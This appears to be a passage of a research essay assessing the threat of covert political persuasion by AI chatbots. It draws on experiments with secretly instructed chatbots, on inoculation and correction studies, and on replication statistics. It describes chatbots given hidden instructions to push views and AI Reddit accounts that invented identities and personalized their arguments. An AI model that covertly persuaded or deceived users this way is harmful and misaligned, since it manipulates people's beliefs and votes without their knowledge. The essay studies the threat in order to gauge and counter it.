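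Corrections can also lose their effect as people forget them. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated statements immediately after a correction and again a month later. Their belief in the false statements rose again when they no longer remembered the correction, but never exceeded its original level. The claims that Swire-Thompson and colleagues corrected were still much less believable after three weeks, so the effect can fade slowly if nobody repeats the falsehood.

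People may keep using false information even when they remember that it was corrected. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the smoke. A correction works better if it supplies another cause, because readers can then use that cause to explain what happened.

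Corrections also often fail to reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 American election, fewer than half of those who visited an untrustworthy website also visited a major fact-checking site. Only 3% of those who read an untrustworthy article that fact-checkers had examined also read the fact-check.

A correction may change a belief without changing the opinion based on it. Nyhan cites studies in which people accepted an unwelcome fact and then blamed someone else for it. A voter might learn that a referendum campaign lied about rents and still vote the way it urged.

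### The same openness helps the persuader

If unwelcome arguments made people hold their views more firmly, fact-checkers could not correct someone who had been misled, but chatbots could not win over users who disagreed with them either. The evidence against this backfire effect suggests that people who will listen to a fact-checker from the other side may also listen to a chatbot that argues for a falsehood.

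After experiments in which GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, belief then dropped by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it had started. With the version without safeguards, it dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 below. Arguments against a theory were also more likely than arguments for it to cause large changes in belief. With the version without safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

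These were ideal conditions for a correction. It arrived immediately, reached everyone, answered the specific claims each person had heard, and came with the news that the first chatbot had been deceiving them. The participants had also started out unsure, and committed believers might have responded differently. Outside an experiment, people misled by a chatbot would have little reason to look for a correction. Participants who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the chatbot's arguments more highly than those who heard the case against it, and their trust in AI rose more.

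A rough calculation shows how much a correction's reach matters. Suppose a hidden instruction exposes 15% of voters to a false claim and raises their belief in it by 12 points. Average belief across all voters then rises by 1.8 points. If 3% of those exposed read a correction that lowers their belief by 15 points, the average falls by only about 0.07 points. If everyone exposed reads it, the whole increase disappears.

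The 3% figure comes from news websites in 2016, and a scandal about a rigged chatbot would reach far more people. But fact-checkers can read a public post and not a private conversation, so they may never learn which claims to answer. The company that runs the chatbot could send each affected user a correction, but not if it rigged the chatbot itself or doesn't know about the instruction.

The claim that corrections fail therefore doesn't depend on the backfire effect, though the effect is cited in support of it. An operator can succeed if corrections arrive after the vote or reach too few people, even if they don't strengthen false beliefs. There is good evidence that corrections often reach too few people.

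### Inoculation and the problem of distrust

If corrections arrive too late, a warning beforehand may work better. Inoculation, or prebunking, shows people a weakened example of a manipulation technique before they encounter a real one. For example, a short video might explain how a false choice between two options works, or a game might have players spread invented news.

A 2023 meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that after inoculation people rated false information as less credible (by 0.36 SD) and true information as slightly more credible (by 0.20 SD). Inoculation had no significant effect on their willingness to share false information. The benefit is modest but useful, as long as people have become better at telling true information from false.

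Critics suspect that training games only make people more suspicious. Suppose that before a game, people call 70% of false headlines false, and 30% of true ones. Afterward, they call 80% of false headlines false, but also 42% of true ones. They are no better at distinguishing true from false, only readier to say "false". Signal detection theory separates the ability to discriminate from this readiness, which it calls response bias.

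Such a change would do more harm than good because most news is true. If 95 of every 100 stories are true, people would reject about 40 true stories instead of about 28, and would accept one false story instead of one or two.

Two teams have used signal detection theory to combine many experiments, and they disagree.

| | Simchon and colleagues | *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* |
|---|---|---|
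| Experiments | 33 | 30 |
| Participants | 37,025 | 30,530 |
| Treatments | Inoculation games and videos | Inoculation, media literacy training, accuracy prompts, payment and others |
| Telling true from false | Improved | No improvement from inoculation |
| Readiness to say "false" | No increase | Increased after inoculation |

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, concluded that organizations can use inoculation widely without making people distrust reliable news. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes their work as a direct rebuttal of an earlier reanalysis of only eight studies. Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, are leading developers of inoculation, so independent confirmation would be useful. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions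 Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reaches the opposite conclusion, although it found some improvement in discrimination after three to four weeks. In that study, only paying people for correct answers improved their judgement without making them more suspicious.

The two analyses pooled different experiments and used different statistical models, which could explain the conflict. The choice of headlines probably matters too, since a game that teaches people to spot emotional language will seem to work well if the false headlines are emotional and the true ones are dull.

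The benefit can be very small on a single difficult topic. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that a warning to think about accuracy made people 0.11 SD better at recognizing false statements that argue for delaying climate action. It made no meaningful difference to how they judged true statements, or false statements in favour of action. This result was exploratory, but it gives no sign that the warning made people more distrustful in general.

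Inoculation also wears off. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments with 11,759 people in which the effects of texts and videos could last for a month, while those of games faded faster. Reminders that strengthened people's memory of the lesson helped the effects last. Corrections fade in a similar way, and they also last longer when people remember them. A country that inoculated its voters a year before a referendum would probably have to do so again shortly before the vote.

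### A short warning about chatbots

Most inoculation research concerns headlines and posts, and it is unclear whether a lesson about emotional language would help against a chatbot that presents dozens of calm factual claims. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning about chatbots. They told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. The warning gave no example of a manipulative argument, so it is simpler than a true inoculation.

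In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each participant's view, except with people near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, participants who had read the warning changed their minds 48% less than those who hadn't (95% interval 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the model would argue, but this gave them no detectable extra protection.

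The reduction looks smaller when measured in points on a 100-point scale. The warning lowered the change by about 2.1 points, a quarter of the estimated average change of 8.4 points without a warning. But that average is very imprecise (0.5 to 16.3), and the two calculations weight the experiments differently. "About half" may therefore be right, but it is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

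The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which is reassuring given the dispute over inoculation. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so the warning could have worked by lowering that trust. Instead, it seems to have made people more careful in the conversation they were about to have.

Among other warnings, the notice about biased search results worked fairly well, but the pop-up about microtargeting and labels on AI-generated content showed little benefit. The more successful warnings told people that the information might be one-sided, whereas a label that only identifies content as AI-generated gives them no reason to doubt it.

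Participants in Orchinik and Rand's experiments read the warning just before a single conversation. Nobody has shown that it would still help after a month, or after people had seen it so often that they stopped reading it. The experiments also concerned political attitudes, where both sides usually have reasonable arguments, so the warning's effect on belief in falsehoods has yet to be tested.

The warning might make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. If it also halved the effect of a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories, some people would keep false beliefs they could have given up. Costello and colleagues' instruction to use only accurate arguments avoids this problem, because it weakened only the case for conspiracy theories. But that safeguard works only if whoever controls the chatbot cooperates, while a school or a newspaper can issue a warning without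 that cooperation.

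## Whether effects in studies survive in ordinary use

A warning can protect people during a persuasive conversation, but most people may never have such a conversation outside a study. Survey experiments pay people to read a message or hold a conversation. This guarantees what Zaller calls reception, so the experiments measure only acceptance.

The people most likely to receive a message can also be the hardest to persuade. People who follow politics closely receive the most political messages but tend to have the firmest views. Suppose half of voters are attentive and would move 2 points if they received a message, and the other half are inattentive and would move 10. A survey experiment that showed everyone the message would find an average effect of 6 points. If the message ordinarily reaches 60% of attentive voters and 5% of inattentive ones, the actual average effect would be 0.85 points.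 Multiplying the survey result by the average reach (32.5%) would give 1.95 points, more than twice the actual effect, because it ignores that the message mostly reaches the voters it persuades least.

### How rarely the subject came up

The eight-week experiment with a hidden instruction shows how hard it is to deliver a message in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on their platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

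The chatbot was instructed to add one or two sentences about basic income at most once per conversation, and to say nothing if there was no natural opening. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations. The researchers had expected nearly all the people concerned to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story and suggested topics, which brought the share to 60% by the end. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

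A mention did not always include an argument for the intended side, and only about half of the participants received such an argument. That explains a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap between the effects of the hidden campaign and one open conversation. Participants who received an argument still changed their views only about a fifth as much as people did after the open conversation.

### Why the people it reached barely moved

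The choice of models can't explain the remaining gap. In a separate survey experiment, the same two models openly argued about basic income and shifted people's views by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

Secrecy doesn't seem to explain it either. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had been secretly told to argue that social media is good for mental health. These participants ended up with attitudes 0.17 SD more favourable than those of people whose chatbot gave a balanced account. A hidden slant can therefore persuade people when the conversation is about the slanted subject.

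In the main experiment, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. If persuasion were proportional to words, 54 words would produce an effect of about 0.09 SD, close to the 0.07 observed. Chatbots persuade best with long, fact-filled arguments, and two sentences in a conversation about a household budget can't include many facts.

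The chatbot also argued less firmly against basic income than for it, often conceding the policy's benefits first. Opponents moved by 0.057 SD when the chatbot argued for basic income, and supporters moved by 0.022 SD when it argued against. In the open conversation, supporters moved further than opponents (0.42 SD versus 0.22 SD), so their smaller response to the hidden campaign was probably due to weak arguments rather than stubbornness.

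Forgetting probably explains some of the gap too. People answered questions immediately after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a hidden argument. Velez and colleagues looked separately at participants who had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey. In this group, the estimated effect on those who received the argument was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. When they widened the window to a week, the estimate fell to 0.09 SD. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because the researchers chose them after seeing the data and participants' own habits determined who was in each group.

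The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings were no more persuaded than the third with the fewest, even though they received an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78. This doesn't fit a simple explanation based on the amount of argument. Perhaps a second short mention adds little to the first, or perhaps people who often discuss money and work already had firmer views.

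### What users noticed

People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were somewhat more likely to say it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and was biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both 0.11 SD). They did not use it measurably less during the experiment, but the researchers paid them for regular use.

This suspicion is unlikely to explain the small change in opinion. People who had the open conversation were far more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (1.55 SD), and their opinions changed ten times as much. Suspicion is mainly a commercial problem for the operator, because outside a study people can switch to another chatbot. Outsiders could also catch the operator by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political.

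Velez and colleagues say their estimate could be too high because the subject was easy and because the payments and suggested topics gave the chatbot more chances to persuade than ordinary use would. They say it could also be too low, since they deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not give the models biased sources. In addition, participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks beforehand, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material.

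The researchers invited 4.97 million registered voters in three states, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the end but cancelled it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have lasted.

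### The price of a persuaded voter

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to pay to get people to talk to one. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that this would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. In each case, they divided the cost of reaching one person by the share of people reached who would change their minds.

In their first survey experiment, a video of a teacher and a conversation with Claude each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points about a month later. The researchers then measured the chatbot's cost using three ways of recruiting people. Advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $3.68 per conversation, including 5 cents to run the model. Offering people a dollar lowered the cost to $2.64, and hiring them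 through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants, cost $2.39. Dividing these costs by the 5-point effect gives $74, $53 and $48 for each additional supporter a month later.

To estimate the cost of ordinary campaigning, the researchers used YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, at 5 cents per view. They assumed that only 1% of the 5-point effect would survive outside the survey, which gives a cost of $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts they had consulted, and the median guess was 14%. They made no such reduction for the chatbot. The table shows the same calculation with other assumptions.

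| Share of the survey effect that survives | YouTube advertisement | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |

In their published comparison, Chen and colleagues assume that an advertisement keeps 1% of its effect in ordinary use and a chatbot keeps 100%. If advertisements keep 14%, a chatbot would cost more for the same effect, even at 100%. A chatbot probably does keep more of its effect, since someone who types a reply must be paying some attention, while a YouTube viewer can look away. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Prolific engaged more willingly than those who came through Meta, so the chatbot's effect would probably shrink too. Their assumptions are reasonable for a study meant to avoid underestimating a danger, but the result is close to a worst case.

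The "persuaded voter" in these figures is someone who changed their answer about college fees, which is easier to achieve than a changed vote. Cheaper models would hardly reduce the cost per persuaded voter, because nearly all of it goes on recruitment. More persuasive models would reduce it further, though a model twice as persuasive would only halve it. The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 did better than campaign advertisements.

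Recruitment also limits how many people can be persuaded. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so at most 5,500 minds could be changed there. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 typed at least two messages. Showing it to 130 million adults would change about 57,000 minds by the researchers' estimate, or 8,000 if 14% of the effect survived.

A company that secretly instructs its own chatbot has none of these costs because it already has the users. Its main obstacles are the lack of opportunities to influence them and the risk of discovery.

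### What ordinary campaigns achieve

Even in-person campaigning usually fails to change people's votes in a general election. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments on letters, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in American elections with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the average effect on the choice of candidate is zero. The table gives the averages for the 40 earlier experiments.

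| Type of election and timing | Effect on votes (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured straight away | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

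An effect of 0.13 points is about one voter in 800. Voters missing the message can't explain such a small effect, because the average effect was still zero in Kalla and Broockman's own experiments, where canvassers spoke to voters face to face. They argue that close to a general election, voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and most vote by party label. Canvassing did work in some cases, such as when an organization had first run large experiments to identify which voters it could persuade. A chatbot company could run such experiments far more cheaply.

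Contact from canvassers or by letter shifted votes on ballot measures, which have no party label, by about three points. This is the better benchmark for a referendum. If a chatbot were as effective and reached 15% of voters, it would move the overall result by about half a point.

Political advertisements have small effects even when researchers make sure that people watch them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The effects were about the same for supporters of both parties, and whether the advertisement attacked or praised a candidate. Their *Errata*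 lists eight errors in the article, none of which changes its conclusions.

Eight weeks of hidden argument about basic income also moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. By this rough comparison, the campaign had about the same effect as one advertisement that people had to watch.

### Undisclosed AI commenters on Reddit

Participants in the chatbot experiments knew they were in a study. The one well-known exception took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post comments there without telling anyone on the forum.

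*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method and analyses the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release. For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies, had a language model choose the best, and posted it after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Others used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their past posts. A third group imitated comments that had earned deltas.

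The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after finishing it. When the moderators made it public in April 2025, users were outraged, and Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers withdrew their draft paper, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

The archive contains comments these systems wrote when readers didn't know they were machines. The AI claimed an identity or experience, such as a profession or a personal trauma, in 43% of the comments. It cited outside sources in 75% and disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93%. Compared with human commenters, it was more adversarial and relied more on outside sources than on experience.

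The archive can't show how persuasive the comments were. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, so some users did credit the comments with changing their minds. But the archive doesn't record which model or version wrote each comment, so nobody can use it to check whether personalization helped. The forum's users had also asked for opposing arguments, so they were unusually willing to hear and accept them.

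The experiment was realistic because the researchers deceived people, but the deception also limits its value as evidence, because no responsible researcher can repeat it to check the result. The withdrawn draft is also a poor basis for any estimate. Hidden persuasion in a heated election, the threat that worries people most, is hard to study for the same reason. To test it properly, researchers would have to deceive voters and risk changing the outcome.

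### Why the danger could still grow

One argument for expecting larger effects is that people increasingly bring up politics with chatbots themselves. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, write that chatbots are replacing search engines as a way to gather information. When a user asks about a referendum, the operator doesn't need to find a way to raise the subject, and the chatbot's answer can be long and full of facts.

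Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in late September 2026 only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But a small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. For example, if 100 voters each have 50 conversations before a referendum, and 15% of the voters ask about it once, only 0.3% of the conversations will concern it. The voters who ask are probably more engaged than average, though, and so harder to persuade.

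Models could also become more persuasive. Extra training has already made chatbots more persuasive in survey experiments, and an operator could train one to notice more openings for persuasion or to persuade better in two sentences. Nobody has tested such a model in ordinary use. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, highlights the finding that AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. The researchers call this "consequential real-world behavior". The donations were real, but the researchers had recruited the donors and arranged the conversations, so they tested whether people accept a persuasive message, not whether they would receive one in ordinary use.

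A small effect can also decide a close election, as Coppock notes about advertising in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020). If a hidden instruction shifts the vote among a chatbot's users by one percentage point, and 30% of voters use that chatbot, the overall vote shifts by 0.3 points. That would reverse the result only if the operator's side would otherwise have won at least 49.7% of the vote. Such close results are uncommon, but an operator with enough elections to choose from would find some.

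The hardest possibility to rule out is influence over years. In the eight-week experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up, but eight weeks may be too short. The test with social media gives a rough idea of what to expect. Its effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 SD in three weeks, so about 84% survived each week. If each week of hidden argument adds an effect d, and all of it fades at that rate, the total after n weeks is

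total = d × (1 − 0.84ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.84)

This levels off at about 6d. It reaches three-quarters of that after eight weeks, so continuing for years would increase the effect by only about a third.

The answer changes if part of the effect never fades. In the experiments with expert persuaders, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If a seventh of each week's effect were permanent, the accumulated permanent part would exceed the rest within a year. Growing trust could have a similar result. Participants' trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, and the hidden argument moved those who trusted the platform by 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 for those who didn't. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and four weeks of data are a weak basis for predicting the effect of an assistant someone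 has relied on for a decade.

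## How far to discount a published finding

An effect can shrink outside the laboratory even if the original study measured it perfectly. Many published effects are also overestimated or don't exist, which calls for a separate discount. A sensible starting point for that discount is how often findings in general hold up when researchers retest them.

### About half of findings replicate

The broadest evidence comes from Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a programme funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size.

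A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a statistically significant result in the original direction. By this test, 55.1% of claims and 49.3% of papers replicated. The second figure gives each paper equal weight, however many of its claims the team tested. For about one paper in ten, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median effect fell from r = 0.25 to r = 0.10, or from medium to small by Funder and Ozer's benchmarks.

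Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. To see why the rate depends on the criterion, suppose an original study of 206 people finds r = 0.25 and a replication with 545 people finds r = 0.10, which are the median sample sizes and effects in the project. The table shows how this pair would do on five of the criteria.

| Criterion for success | Papers that met it | The example |
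|---|---|---|
| Original and replication data, pooled, give a significant effect | 75% | Succeeds (pooled r = 0.14) |
| Replication effect is in the range expected given both sample sizes | 51% | Succeeds, narrowly |
| Replication is significant in the same direction | 49% | Succeeds |
| Replication effect is inside the original's 95% interval (0.12 to 0.37) | 39% | Fails |
| Original effect is inside the replication's 95% interval (0.02 to 0.18) | 29% | Fails |

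Pooling is generous because it counts the original result again, and the project included only positive results. The last two criteria are strict because they require the effects to be similar in size, so even a replication that finds a much larger effect counts as a failure. None of these criteria tests whether the effect is as large as the threat requires, which matters most for a threat model.

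Replication also can't show that researchers have interpreted a result correctly, because the original study and the replication may share a flaw. For example, people's preference for advertisements matched to their personality is replicable, but it doesn't show that matched advertisements persuade more people.

The one-half figure may not apply to recent research on AI, because journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data and code. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, cites a study of economics and political science papers from 2022 and 2023 in which 85% of results could be reproduced from the original data and code, compared with 54% in SCORE. The higher rate shows more careful work, but it doesn't show that more findings would hold up with new participants.

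### Predicting which findings will hold up

Replication is slow and expensive, so SCORE also asked people to predict the results, and they did clearly better than a coin toss. One method was a prediction market, and in the other people discussed each claim in groups before giving estimates. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76% and 78%, using the scoring most favourable to each method. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* gives median rates of 73% for the market and 68% for the groups, based on only 37 replications.

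Machines have done worse at predicting replication. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that SCORE's three automated systems could not tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. A later public competition used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Giving every claim a 50% chance scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat that in the first round, but all 15 did in the second. In the third, on health behaviour, only eight of 15 did, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. Still, 61% of the claims the models rated most likely to replicate did so, compared with 29% of those they rated least likely.

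A simple statistical forecast predicts whether findings will replicate about as well as a prediction market of experts. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) based their forecasts on the general pattern of results in each field and the original p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect). Their Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 0.216, against 0.220 for prediction markets. They estimate that a psychology finding with p = 0.05 has only a 22% chance of being significant again in a study of the same size. The estimate rises to 37% at p = 0.01 and 80% at about p = 0.00005.

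The correction to the study of debates with GPT-4 raised the p-value for the benefit of personalization from 0.04 to 0.07, which crosses the conventional threshold for significance. If the estimates for psychology apply, the chance of a significant result in a repeat of the same size was only about one in four before the correction and about one in five after it. In that case the evidence was already weak, and the correction should not have changed anyone's mind much.

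Forecasts are still a poor substitute for replication. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and replication results, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.69.

### The probability that a significant result is true

Three quantities determine how far to trust a significant result. The first is the prior, the probability that the claim was true before anyone ran the study. Statistical power is the probability that the study finds a significant effect if there is one. The false-positive rate is the probability that it finds one when there is none, and is usually set at 5%. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined them in a formula that can be written as

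probability that the result is true = (power × prior) ÷ [power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior)]

The fraction divides the share of studies that correctly find an effect by the share that find an effect, correctly or not.

A surprising claim might have a 10% prior probability of being true, and a small study of it might have 20% power. Out of 1,000 such studies, 100 would test a true claim, and 20 of those would find the effect. The other 900 would test a false claim, and 45 of those (5%) would find an effect by chance. Only 20 of the 65 significant results, or 31%, would be true.

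In a preregistered study, researchers publish their analysis plan beforehand. If a large preregistered study has 95% power and tests a claim with a prior of 50%, a significant result is 95% likely to be true. Out of 1,000 such studies, 475 would correctly find an effect and 25 would find one by chance.

Some of that difference comes from the prior, but power matters too. *The N-Pact Factor* describes the common mistake of thinking that power no longer matters once a study has found something. If the study of the surprising claim had 80% power instead of 20%, the probability that its result was true would rise from 31% to 64%.

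Ioannidis also allowed for bias, where some studies that should have found nothing report an effect anyway, for example because researchers tried several analyses and published the best one. If this happens in 20% of such studies, the probability for the small study falls from 31% to 14%. For the large study it would fall from 95% to 80%, but preregistration makes this kind of bias much harder.

Replication can quickly change these probabilities, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens pointed out in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (2007). If a second study with 95% power confirms the surprising claim, its probability rises from 31% to 89%. If that study finds no effect, the probability falls to about 2%. If the second study has only 20% power, finding no effect lowers the probability only to 27%, because such a small study would usually miss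 a real effect. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence against a finding unless the study was large. The backfire effect lost credibility because experiments with thousands of participants failed to find it.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but called the mathematical proof based on this formula partly circular because its assumptions prevent any study from providing strong evidence. The formula treats p = 0.049 and p = 0.00001 alike, although the second is far stronger evidence.

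The formula also treats each claim as either true or false, but real effects vary in size. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated research in which effects varied continuously and counted a claim as true if its effect exceeded 0.5 SD. Their results were similar to the formula's. For a well-run, adequately powered trial, the probability that a claim was true was between 76% and 84%, depending on how they assumed effects were distributed, compared with 85% under the formula.

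A cut-off of 0.5 SD would be far too high for AI persuasion, because almost every effect in this field would count as false, including some that could decide a close referendum. The cut-off should be the smallest effect that would make the threat work, which depends on how many people the operator can reach and how close the vote is.

### Why weak studies exaggerate, and how to correct for it

Studies with low statistical power usually overstate the effects they find, because only their largest estimates reach significance. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that this exaggeration always grows as power falls.

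The table applies their formulas to a message that truly moves people by 0.1 SD. The last column will be explained below.

| People in each of two groups | Power | Average exaggeration in significant results | Share of the estimate to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 4.8 times | 50% |
| 500 | 35% | 1.7 times | 91% |
| 5,000 | More than 99% | Almost none | 99% |

With 50 people per group, about one significant result in 11 would even point the wrong way, suggesting that the message put people off.

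Low power is common outside psychology too. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) estimated the power of 23,747 medical trials and found a median of 13%. At that power, significant results overstate the true effect by a factor of 2.9 on average, compared with 1.09 at 85% power.

Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling an estimate towards zero, and pulls harder when the estimate is less precise. In the simplest version, which assumes that true effects in a field follow a bell curve centred on zero,

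corrected effect = observed effect × T² ÷ (T² + SE²)

Here T is the standard deviation of true effects in the field and SE is the study's standard error. Suppose T is 0.2 SD. A study with 50 people per group has a standard error of 0.2, so we should halve an observed effect of 0.4 SD to 0.2. With 5,000 people per group, the standard error is 0.02 and the estimate of 0.4 hardly changes.

The discount for a small study depends heavily on T. If true effects in the field are typically half as large, so that T is 0.1, we should keep only a fifth of the small study's estimate but 96% of the large one's. Shrinkage is also correct only on average, so it will leave the estimate too high for some messages and too low for others.

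The experiment on X's ranked feed is a useful test because it was medium-sized. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions by 0.12 SD, with a standard error of about 0.04. If T is 0.1 for changes to a feed, the corrected effect is about 0.10. If T is 0.05, it is about 0.07.

### Different weaknesses need different discounts

SCORE's figures don't apply to every study. They describe a typical published finding when we know nothing else about it, and the typical original study had about 200 participants. The chatbot experiments, with 76,977 participants, need almost no shrinkage for selection, but they may still need a large discount for external validity because the eight-week hidden campaign achieved so little.

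A small field experiment may have a realistic setting, but its estimate could be far too high because of chance and selective publication. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) adjusts separately for selective publication and for the characteristics of the place where the new study will run.

A reader also risks discounting the same weakness twice. Suppose a sceptic reads that a persuasion technique has an effect of r = 0.25. The sceptic cuts this to 0.10 because of SCORE, halves it because the study was small, and halves it again because journals prefer positive results, leaving 0.025, a tenth of the original. But small samples and selective publication are among the main reasons effects shrank in SCORE, so the first cut already accounted for much of both.

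Publication bias is especially easy to count twice. Vu and Faridani show that once we know a finding's p-value, publication bias doesn't change its chance of replicating, provided that journals select results only by their p-values. A journal that rejects most results with p = 0.20 changes how many such results we see, but not how likely each one is to replicate. They attribute low replicability to low statistical power instead. Someone who has already discounted a finding for its weak p-value should not discount it further just because publication bias exists.

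Some published estimates already include a correction. The 0.37 SD estimate for the illusory truth effect allows for publication bias, and the 0.034 SD estimate from the hidden campaign reflects how few people the argument reached. Multiplying the 0.034 SD estimate by the share of people reached would discount for poor reach twice.

Errors in discounting compound when a threat model multiplies several effects. If the estimates for reach, acceptance, persistence and action are each twice as high as they should be, the estimated final effect is 16 times too high. If the estimates were right and a cautious analyst halves each one, the estimated effect is one-sixteenth of what it should be.

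### Combining uncertain premises

Suppose a threat model has four premises, each with a 50% chance of being true, and that they are independent, so that learning whether one is true tells us nothing about the others. If the conclusion needs all four, its probability is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%.

If any one of the four is enough, the conclusion fails only when all of them are false, so its probability is

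1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375, or about 94%.

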